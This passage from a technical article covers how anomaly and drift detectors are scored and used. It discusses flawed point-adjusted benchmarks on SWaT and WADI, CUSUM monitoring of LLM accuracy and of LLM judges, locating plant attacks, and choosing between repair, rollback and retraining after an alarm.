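| With point adjustment | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

SWaT includes a ten-hour attack that contains about 65% of all attack readings. The detector uses no information about the plant, but it has a better than 99.9% chance of flagging at least one reading in an attack that long, and one such hit gives a recall of about 0.65.

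Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, compared random scores with seven published detectors on five datasets. They also tested two simple baselines: an untrained neural network and the size of the readings themselves. Each detector used the alarm limit that gave it the best score. The table shows the F1 scores for the two water testbeds, where GDN was the best of the seven.

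| Source of the scores | SWaT, adjusted | SWaT, unadjusted | WADI, adjusted | WADI, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.969 | 0.216 | 0.965 | 0.109 |
| GDN | 0.935 | 0.81 | 0.855 | 0.57 |
| Untrained network | 0.869 | 0.789 | 0.695 | 0.331 |
| Size of the readings | 0.873 | 0.781 | 0.694 | 0.353 |

With point adjustment, random numbers beat all seven detectors on four of the five datasets. The exception was a dataset of server recordings, where anomalies last only 90 readings on average and are harder to hit by chance. Without the adjustment, random numbers did about as well as a detector that flags every reading, which would score 0.22 on SWaT and 0.11 on WADI.

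The untrained network is a harder baseline to beat. Its outputs are close to zero, so its prediction error is roughly the size of the readings and can reveal attacks that push a sensor far outside its usual range. GDN beat both simple baselines on four datasets, while the other six detectors each did so on at most one. A new monitor should also have to beat a trivial baseline, such as a fixed limit on the raw signal.

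One way to correct a score for luck comes from the comparison of clusterings, and *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) applies it to detectors:

corrected score = (score − expected random score) / (perfect score − expected random score).

By this formula, GDN's unadjusted score on SWaT becomes 0.76, while its point-adjusted score falls below zero.

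### Fairer ways to count

The comparison of GeCo with other detectors counted each attack once and listed false alarms separately, so the ten-hour attack had no more weight than a short one. An alarm that occurs during an attack by chance can still count as a detection. If alarms came at random as often as DAICS gave false alarms on SWaT, about 80% of 15-minute attacks would contain one. DAICS's result with a five-second minimum is more convincing, because its false alarm rate was lower and random alarms at that rate would occur in only about 40% of such attacks.

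Kim, Choi and colleagues propose giving credit for a whole attack only if the detector flags more than a chosen percentage of it. They averaged the F1 score on SWaT over all percentages from 0 to 100 and got 0.88 for a trained network and 0.41 for random numbers. This rule suits detectors whose alarm stays on throughout an attack. A CUSUM whose total returns to zero after each alarm flags only a few readings in each attack, so the rule would count many of its detections as misses.

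A time limit makes more sense for a CUSUM. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) and *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describe a rule that counts an attack as detected only if an alarm comes within the attack's first k readings. Random alarms do much worse under this rule, and the operator can set k to match the time available for preventing damage.

Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, list nine properties that a score should have, such as getting worse with each extra false alarm and better with earlier detection. None of the 37 scores they examined has all nine. They propose a new one that does, but someone must still decide how many extra false alarms to accept for earlier detection. Reporting the false-alarm interval, the detection delay and the share of anomalies missed leaves that decision to the people who will receive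 the alarms.

Even a sound score can be misleading if researchers report only their best run. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested random detectors on the scores that have replaced point adjustment and counted how often they came within 10% of the best of six real detectors. One popular score, affiliation F1, gives credit for alarms close in time to an anomaly. On this score, a single random run came that close on 11% of 250 recordings, and the best of 41 random runs did on 98%. For VUS-PR, a score based on precision and recall, the figures were 2% and 8%. A team that tries many random seeds or settings should choose one before the final test or report how many it tried.

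Point adjustment is still in use. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) reports a point-adjusted F1 alongside two other scores and calls all three widely adopted. It also acknowledges that point adjustment can overestimate performance.

### Problems with the test data

Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, argue that the most popular public datasets are so poor that no score on them can show progress. They examined datasets from Yahoo, NASA, the software company Numenta and a research group that recorded computer servers. Many anomalies were so obvious that a single line of code could find them, and a single line was enough for 316 of Yahoo's 367 recordings.

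That result shows that the anomalies are easy to separate from normal data, but not that the line of code would make a good detector. Wu and Keogh searched for its constants separately for each recording, using the labeled anomalies, whereas an operator has to choose the settings before the fault occurs.

Wu and Keogh also object to how anomalies are labeled and when they occur. Numenta's record of New York taxi rides labels five events as anomalies, including Thanksgiving and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven more that were equally unusual, such as Independence Day, and flagging those lowers a detector's score. Some recordings consist mostly of anomalies. In others, the anomaly tends to come near the end, so a program that always flags the last reading scores well. Adding changes at random times avoids this last problem.

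Wu and Keogh call for researchers to abandon these datasets and offer a replacement, the UCR archive, in which each recording contains exactly one anomaly. Scoring is simple because the detector only has to locate it. But the archive doesn't test whether a detector can tell if an anomaly is present, so it cannot measure how often a monitor gives a false alarm. Wu and Keogh say researchers should measure this separately.

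Later researchers have disputed parts of the criticism. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2022) kept the server data after a visual inspection showed that most of the labels were accurate. This answers the complaint about labels but doesn't address the one about easy anomalies. *PaAno* (2026) calls it unrealistic to assume that an anomaly appears only once.

Qiu and colleagues built a benchmark, TAB, that runs every method with the same data splits and scoring. It has 1,635 recordings of single signals and 29 datasets with several sensors, whereas more than half of the studies in their survey used four or fewer datasets of the latter kind. On single signals, simple methods such as k-means clustering did best. With several sensors, some neural networks also did well. Large general-purpose models, including language models, performed relatively poorly.

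TAB keeps several of the datasets that Wu and Keogh wanted to abandon, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge doubts about those datasets' labels. They also took some single signals from larger datasets and kept only those on which at least one method had an AUC above 0.85. This filter removes broken recordings but also faults that every method misses, so the results may make detection look easier than it is.

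Scores are much lower on TSB-AD, a benchmark of 1,070 recordings that its makers inspected. *LEAP* (2026) reports scores on VUS-PR, a measure on which a perfect detector scores 1. On the recordings with several sensors, the best prediction-based deep network scores 0.41, and the best from another family scores 0.48. Results like these help a team choose which methods to try, but the team can only find the false-alarm interval on its system from its own healthy records.

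### A threshold that did not transfer between language models

Two studies from November 2026 tested monitors on AI systems. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, built 100-turn conversations in which a language model had to track something, such as the stock in several warehouses. Each turn reported new events and asked a question, and a program computed the correct answer. Three models each went through 30 conversations. The difficulty stayed constant in 12 of these and changed at known turns in the other 18, for example from easy to hard at turn 51.

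When the models saw the whole conversation, their accuracy fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 within about twenty turns, even when the questions did not get harder, so there was no stable period from which to take a baseline. For most monitor settings that tracked accuracy, no threshold met the target of limiting false alarms to 5% of the conversations with constant difficulty.

Signals computed without the correct answers did not help detect the failure. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08, while the similarity between its repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98 because it kept giving the same wrong account of the warehouse.

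Şenol then replaced the conversation with a short, correct summary of the current state, which prevented the collapse and left only the planned changes in difficulty. A CUSUM tracked average accuracy over the last 20 turns. Şenol developed the CUSUM's rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. Within 33 turns of the change, the CUSUM detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B.

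The monitor's design caused part of this failure. It waited for 20 turns to fill its first average and then ignored the first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. Şenol later tried a CUSUM on the individual answers, with a baseline from the first 30 turns and thresholds set on GPT-4o-mini. On that model, it detected 13 of 18 drifting conversations with no false alarms. On Llama-3 70B, the same thresholds detected 14 of 18, but also gave alarms in 3 of the 12 conversations where difficulty had not changed. Testing only on drifting conversations would have made the thresholds appear to work slightly better on Llama-3 70B than on GPT-4o-mini.

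A simpler rule based on the coherence of the model's reasoning has the same problem. In conversations with Llama-3 70B, it raised an alarm in 11 of the 18 that drifted (61%), but also in 6 of the 12 that did not (50%).

A single conversation also contains too little evidence. For a one-time test on the average of n independent answers, Şenol derives the smallest drop in accuracy that it can reliably detect:

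smallest drop = (1.64 σ₀ + 0.84 σ₁) / √n.

Here σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single answer, scored 1 or 0, before and after the drop. The constants correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection. With a normal accuracy of 0.8 and 20 answers, the smallest detectable drop is about 0.24. A monitor that tests at every turn needs a stricter limit, which raises the smallest detectable drop to 0.38. In simulations of the detectors that Şenol used, one conversation was enough to detect only drops of about 0.5, but the real drops were between 0.1 and 0.3.

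Combining conversations helps because each one increases n. In the simulations, combining six was enough to detect a drop of 0.2, and combining 18 was enough for 0.1. When Şenol combined the real conversations in groups of six, a CUSUM detected all three kinds of planned change in both models. It also gave a false alarm in one of the four groups without a change. Each model had only two such groups. Even if neither gives an alarm, the true false alarm rate per group could be as high as 78%. With no alarms in 12 groups, it could be at most 22%.

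### Window size and waiting time

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested monitors for drones that classify what they photograph. They trained three image models on one collection of aerial photographs and used two others as the shifted data. On the harder collection, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% for the smallest model and from 98.8% to 91.5% for the largest.

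One study compared four statistical tests from each of two free software libraries, Alibi-Detect and NannyML. Each test compared a window of 16, 32 or 64 new images with the original ones. Detection generally improved with larger windows, but by very different amounts. The Cramér–von Mises test in Alibi-Detect detected the shift consistently even with 16 images, while NannyML's Hellinger distance rarely detected it with small windows.

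Almansour and Tonguz timed the calculations but left out the wait for a window to fill, because that wait depends on how fast images arrive. At one image a second, it is 16 seconds for the smallest window and 64 for the largest. A larger window can therefore be slower even if it detects shifts more reliably. Suppose a test detects a shift in half of all 16-image windows and in every 64-image window. The small window needs two attempts on average, or 32 images, which is half the wait for the large one. But it runs four times as many tests, so at the same error rate per test it gives four times as many false alarms. The study reports detection rates only for shifted windows. Singh's results with small batches are a reason to run the same tests on unshifted windows too.

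A third library, PyTorch-OOD, scores each image separately, so it doesn't have to wait for more images. Its best method had an AUC of 0.77 with the smallest model, and a threshold low enough to catch 95% of shifted images also flagged 85% of normal ones.

A CUSUM could accumulate these scores from one image to the next, although the study did not try this. If the scores were normally distributed, an AUC of 0.77 would correspond to a shift of about 1.1 standard deviations. With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, a CUSUM would detect that shift after about nine images and give a false alarm every 938 images. The real scores are not normally distributed, because if they were, the limit would flag 72% of normal images instead of 85%. Successive drone photographs also overlap, so false alarms would probably be more frequent.

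## Responding to an alarm

An alarm shows that the accumulated signal has left its baseline, but not why. The cause may be chance, which a team can test by resetting the total to zero, leaving the baseline unchanged and continuing to monitor. With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, chance alone produces another alarm within 20 observations about 2% of the time, while a lasting shift of one standard deviation produces one after about ten observations on average. A shift of half a standard deviation takes about 38, so a short period without an alarm does not rule out a small change. With daily figures, this test takes weeks, and the team should look for a cause in the meantime.

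### The order of checks

The date when the total was last zero is a rough estimate of when the change began, so the search for a cause can start with events around that date. The table starts with the causes that are usually easiest to check.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Broken data pipeline | Missing values, row counts, age of the data, log of recent releases | A failed job or a release near the start date |
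| Changed measuring instrument | Score a fixed set of labelled items again | The scores of the fixed items have moved |
| Harmless change in inputs | Compare groups of users, and look for known events | A different mix of users, with steady results in each group |
| Harmful change | Label a sample of recent cases | More errors than the baseline predicts |
| Change in the model or its prompt | Run saved inputs through the old and new versions | Worse answers to the same inputs |

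The last check is quick if the team itself changed the model, because the release is in the log. It takes longer when a provider changes a hosted model without notice, or when a fault appears only in some sessions, like the Claude Code bug that affected only sessions left idle for an hour.

Checks after an alarm start with the data pipeline because pipelines often fail. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banks, online shops and technology firms. Data faults were the dominant kind of failure in six of the seven groups. One team needed two weeks to trace a rise in false positives to a configuration change several steps upstream. Another found after some months that a filter had been removing a quarter of its data. Teams usually store versions of their code and settings,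 but one participant said nobody automatically compares them with the monitoring charts.

Checking whether several signals moved together and how many user groups were affected can shorten the search for an alarm's cause. One team takes a shift in an input seriously only if several signals move together, such as the share of missing values and the model's predictions. The same team once saw predictions go wrong across its user groups, with more false positives in some and more false negatives in others. The cause was an outage in a system that supplied the data, whereas a holiday or a sales campaign would probably have affected only some groups.

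*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) suggests that if a shift is already present in the data entering the pipeline, its cause may lie outside the system. But shifts that look the same on a chart can have different causes. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, give the example of a shop whose records show fewer page visits by young users. A campaign aimed at older shoppers would be harmless, a competitor's sale might make retraining necessary, and a changed data format would call for a repair.

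### Location and cause in plants

A plant operator starts with more information because each residual belongs to a particular sensor or actuator. GeCo's alarms were usually at or near the attacked component. Other detectors locate attacks less precisely. In *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) tested five detectors on attacks from SWaT and WADI and on manipulations of a simulated chemical plant. At the time of the alarm, the attacked component had the largest residual in only 8–39% of detected attacks, depending on the detector. Its residual was among the ten largest in 35–72%.

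Attacks are hard to locate partly because their effects spread. In one SWaT attack, a falsified chemical reading produced a residual too small to trigger an alarm. The detector raised an alarm more than 100 seconds later, when other parts of the plant had reacted and their residuals had grown too.

Fung and colleagues also tried methods that estimate how much each input contributed to the prediction error. These worked better on data from the start of an attack than on data from just before the alarm. With one detector, the best method's ranking of the attacked component improved from the top 25% to the top 11% on average. Rankings by residual size improved little with the earlier data. Operators do not know when an attack started, but they can estimate this from when the CUSUM was last zero.

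Later work has not solved the problem of identifying which components were attacked. In *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), the three top-ranked components included none of the attacked ones for 10 of the first 24 SWaT attacks listed.

Locating a problem correctly is not enough to identify its cause. In *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed (2026) simulated four oil wells with 15 instruments, whose readings could go wrong because of wear, weather or an attack. Their classifier correctly identified 42% of attacks at the time of the alarm and 73% six hours later. Early on, an attack looks much like a faulty sensor, and the researchers had made some attacks and faults almost identical.

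A second measurement of the same quantity can help identify the cause of an alarm. *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020) recommends comparing redundant sensors to distinguish faults from attacks, which works as long as the attacker has not compromised all of them. An AI product scored by a judge needs a similar check, because its scores can fall either when the product gets worse or when the judge becomes stricter.

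### Has the product changed, or the judge?

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) checks the judge against a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. The product cannot affect these answers or their human scores, so if the judge starts to score them differently, the judge must have changed.

In Li's main setup, a cheap judge scores every answer from the product and a stronger judge scores about 30% of them. The main monitor combines the two and raises an alarm if quality falls. After every fifth answer, the strong judge also scores one item drawn at random from a fixed set of 200. The second monitor computes

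gap = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2.

Scores run from 0 to 1, so the gap does too. Its baseline is the average gap when the original judge scores the whole set. As in the method of Zhou and colleagues, an imaginary gambler then bets on a change. A bet that the judge has become stricter multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + λ (baseline gap − new gap),

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier results. A bet that the judge has become more lenient reverses the sign of the bracket. With five qualities to score, such as helpfulness and correctness, there are ten bets, and the monitor raises an alarm when any of them reaches 100 times its starting wealth. The chance that it ever gives a false alarm is at most 10%, however long it runs.

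A stricter judge also lowers the product's scores, so the main monitor may raise its alarm first. Li therefore waits for a guard window of W answers before attributing the alarm to a change in the product.

| Alarm on the product's scores | Alarm on the fixed set | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No change |
| No | Yes | The judge changed |
| Yes | Yes, earlier or at most W answers later | The judge changed |
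| Yes | No, or more than W answers later | The product changed |

Li tested the rule on answers from AI assistants and on summaries of online posts, in streams of 1,200 items where any change occurred at item 300. The declines in the product were simulated, but both judge changes were real. In one, a newer Gemini model replaced the original judge, and in the other, the original judge received a stricter prompt.

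| What changed | Expected verdicts, assistant answers | Expected verdicts, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New judge version | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt, W = 50 | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt, W = 150 | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt, W = 300 | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Product only | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Nothing | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |

The new version raised most of the judge's average scores by only 0.02 to 0.07. Detecting this change took about 500 answers, or 100 scores from the fixed set. The rule never attributed the change to the product, partly because the main monitor detects only falling scores. The stricter prompt was a better test because it lowered most scores. Its effect was larger on the summaries, so it was easier to recognise there.

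In half of the runs with the stricter prompt, the product had also got worse. Li still counts "the judge changed" as the right verdict in these runs, because a changed judge makes the main alarm unreliable. A team that stopped at that verdict would miss a real decline, so it should establish a new baseline for the judge and then examine the product again.

Evidence from the fixed set must also accumulate quickly enough. With 50 items and one re-scoring every 20 answers, the rule attributed the alarm to the product in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed. That test used an artificial drop in the judge's scores and a guard window of 50.

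Li also gave the scores from the fixed set of assistant answers to two older methods.

| Method | False alarms when nothing changed | New version detected | Stricter prompt detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's betting method | 3% | 97% | 97% |
| Rolling z-test | 75% | 73% | 73% |
| Calibrated Page–Hinkley test | 8% | 8% | 65% |

The rolling z-test compares recent scores with the baseline after every new score, at a 5% error rate and without correcting for repeated testing. It raised an alarm before the change in 16 of 60 runs. Early alarms do not count as detections, which is presumably also why the betting method is listed at 97% here and 60 of 60 above.

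The Page–Hinkley test is closely related to CUSUM. It accumulates deviations and compares the total with its lowest value so far. Li set the threshold using 60 streams that contained no change. The test detected the new version no more often than it gave false alarms, though it did better on the summaries, with a detection rate of 40%. These results do not rule out using a CUSUM for the task, since an allowance larger than the shift would hide the shift, and a smaller one might have worked better.

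The fixed set works like a calibration standard for a sensor. A technician who suspects a pH probe can dip it in a solution with a pH of exactly 7. If it reads 7.3, the probe is off, whatever is happening in the plant. But a probe can be accurate at pH 7 and wrong at pH 4, and a judge can likewise change only on some topics, such as programming. Li pools all topics, so a change in one may be too diluted to detect. The human scores can also go out of date if people's idea of a good answer changes.

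The method detects changes in the judge's average score, not in its accuracy. It raises no alarm if the judge has always been too generous, because the gap is steady, or if the judge's errors grow equally in both directions.

Li's full system costs about 64–71% as much as having the strong judge score every answer, and re-scoring the fixed set accounts for about 20 percentage points of that. After an alarm, a team can re-score all 200 items at once instead of waiting for one item at a time. This costs about 31 cents at Li's price of $0.00156 per call. If individual scores typically change by 0.2, the average change is accurate to about 0.014, which is enough to detect most of the effects of the stricter prompt. Continuous re-scoring is still useful because a more lenient judge can hide a decline in the product without triggering the main alarm.

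### Estimating the gain from a repair

Once a team finds a data fault, it needs to know whether the fault affects the model's performance. Correct answers may not arrive for weeks, and several faults may be present at once. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) estimates how the model would perform on old, labelled cases if those cases had today's faults and mix of people.

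Their main example is a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because a failed database join replaces some people's listening figures with zeros. Those people are no more likely to leave than before, but the model now receives false information about them.

Suppose the age is missing for 60% of current subscribers and the pipeline fills in 33. The test removes the age from 60% of the old cases and fills in 33 there too. It then reweights the old cases to match current subscribers, using only features that the fault has not affected, such as country and listening. Finally, it runs the model on the altered cases and compares the predictions with the known outcomes. To estimate the value of a repair, it repeats the calculation without that fault:

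repair gain = performance with this fault repaired − performance with all current faults.

Both calculations use the current population and leave the other faults in place, so the order of repairs can affect the estimated gain from each.

Leest and colleagues tested the method on twelve public datasets from the TableShift benchmark, and on records of subscribers, taxi trips and loans. The populations differed naturally, and they added faults such as missing fields, outdated data and changed units. The table gives their average error, in percentage points, in estimating a model's current accuracy with missing data.

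| Method | TableShift | Subscribers | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume that accuracy has not changed | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Reweight on all recorded inputs | 2.6 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Reproduce only the fault | 2.7 | 12.3 | 5.6 |
| Reproduce the fault and the population | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Reproducing both was usually best, but for the F1 score on the loans, assuming no change was more accurate when data were missing. Including the current population improved the average estimate of repair gains in every reported combination of dataset, fault and measure. For subscribers with missing data, the error in the estimated accuracy gain fell from 1.6 points to 0.9.

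In a simulated twelve-week run on the subscriber data, labels arrived 37 days late and five faults developed at the same time. In week 6, a failed join affected many records, but repairing it would hardly have helped. Correcting a table of payment methods would have helped most. In week 12, restoring outdated listening data would have lowered the F1 score, because the model would have missed more people who were about to leave.

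In week 8 of the same run, the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled and the model's performance fell sharply, but the estimate did not reflect the drop. The method cannot detect a new relation between inputs and outcomes from old labels, so it cannot replace labelling recent cases. In the main experiments, Leest and colleagues also assumed that the team had already identified the faults. When they left some of four simultaneous faults unidentified, the estimates got worse but remained useful.

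### Choosing an action

Engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) said that different data errors need different responses and that the right response is hard to determine. The main responses to an alarm require different evidence, and only some of these responses require a new baseline.

| Action | Evidence needed | What to do with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | A located fault, and a test in which the repair helps | Reset the total, keep the baseline |
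| Roll back | The earlier version does better on the same recent inputs | Reset the total, restore that version's baseline |
| Recalibrate | The model still ranks cases well, but its probabilities are off | Reset the total, estimate a new baseline |
| Retrain | More errors or worse ranking on sound, labelled recent data | Reset the total, estimate a new baseline |
| Accept a new baseline | A known, lasting and harmless cause, and good results on a labelled sample | Reset the total, use data from after the change |

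*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) makes a similar distinction between recalibrating and retraining. Moderate shifts may distort only the probabilities, while severe ones can also damage the ranking. Its rule triggers no action when the inputs drift but the model remains reliable.

A model retrained on faulty data learns the fault. The system in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* therefore retrains only if it has detected drift, has enough labels and has measured a drop in performance. It then tests the new model in two stages before full release. If the new model performs worse, the system restores the old one, resets the detector and pauses retraining. After a data fault, the pause lasts until the data recover or a time limit expires.

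This caution did not always help. On 11 of 13 data streams, the system did better without the trial stages when the penalty for retraining was no greater than the penalty for one wrong prediction. At higher retraining penalties, the full system beat three simpler policies on four streams, each within a limited range of penalties. On the stream designed to test corrupted data, it rolled models back as intended but still did worse than policies that only retrained. However, the scoring counted every error equally, so these results are weak evidence about systems where one bad release could do serious harm.

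The response that suits the most likely cause of an alarm does not always have the lowest expected cost. Aljumaily and colleagues assigned illustrative costs to three responses. Sending maintenance costs 1 unit if the sensor is faulty but 50 if there is an attack. Calling the security team costs 8 units for a fault and 2 for an attack, and asking an analyst to investigate costs 3 and 6. If a fault has a probability of 80% and an attack 20%, the expected costs are 10.8 units for maintenance, 6.8 for security and 3.6 for the analyst.

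In a simulation, acting on the most likely cause cost about twice as much as sending every alarm to security when normal operation and the three causes had equal weight. When attacks were rare, acting on the most likely cause cost slightly less. Choosing the action with the lowest expected cost, with referral to an analyst as an option, was better in both cases. Waiting six hours reduced the cost further, but the calculation assumed that an attack does no extra damage during the wait.

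Resetting the total while the cause is unknown does little harm, since a lasting shift will build it up again. Updating the baseline is riskier because it can make a fault look normal, as the moving baseline on SWaT did with the ten-hour attack, and because it makes a later repair harder to verify. Suppose a fault raises a model's error rate from 10% to 13% and the team adopts 13% as the baseline. When a repair brings the rate back to 10%, the drop looks like a new change. If the fault returns, the rate goes back to 13% and the monitor raises no alarm.

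A team under pressure may want to silence the monitor. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) describes engineers who silenced alerts after too many false ones, at the risk of missing real declines. Marking the alarm as under investigation and keeping the old baseline is safer.

When a new baseline is justified, it needs data that someone has confirmed are normal. Aljumaily and colleagues' detector gave 0.55 false alarms a day when they moved it unchanged to a new simulated site, and 0.036 a day after they refitted its model and baseline to normal data from that site. They could be sure those data were normal because the data came from a simulator, but a team working with a real system would have to check.

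### An example from alarm to decision

Suppose a judge scores a sample of a support chatbot's answers every day. The daily average is normally 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The CUSUM has an allowance of 0.5 standard deviations and a threshold of 5. On 9 March it raises an alarm for falling scores. Its running total was last zero on 3 March, and the average score since then has been 0.74, which is 1.5 standard deviations below the baseline.

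The log for 4 March shows an import of new help pages and an edit to the prompt that asks for shorter answers. The help pages are complete and up to date. When the judge scores its 200 fixed answers again, their average moves by only 0.003. The mix of questions is the same as in February, and the scores have fallen in every topic.

The team then runs 200 questions from February through the old and new prompts, with the same help pages. People grade the answers without knowing which prompt produced them. They find 12% of the old prompt's answers inadequate and 21% of the new prompt's, mostly because the shorter answers leave out steps. The team restores the old prompt, resets the total to zero and keeps the baseline at 0.80. If the scores of the fixed answers had fallen by 0.06, the team would first have restored the old judge or estimated a new baseline for the changed one.
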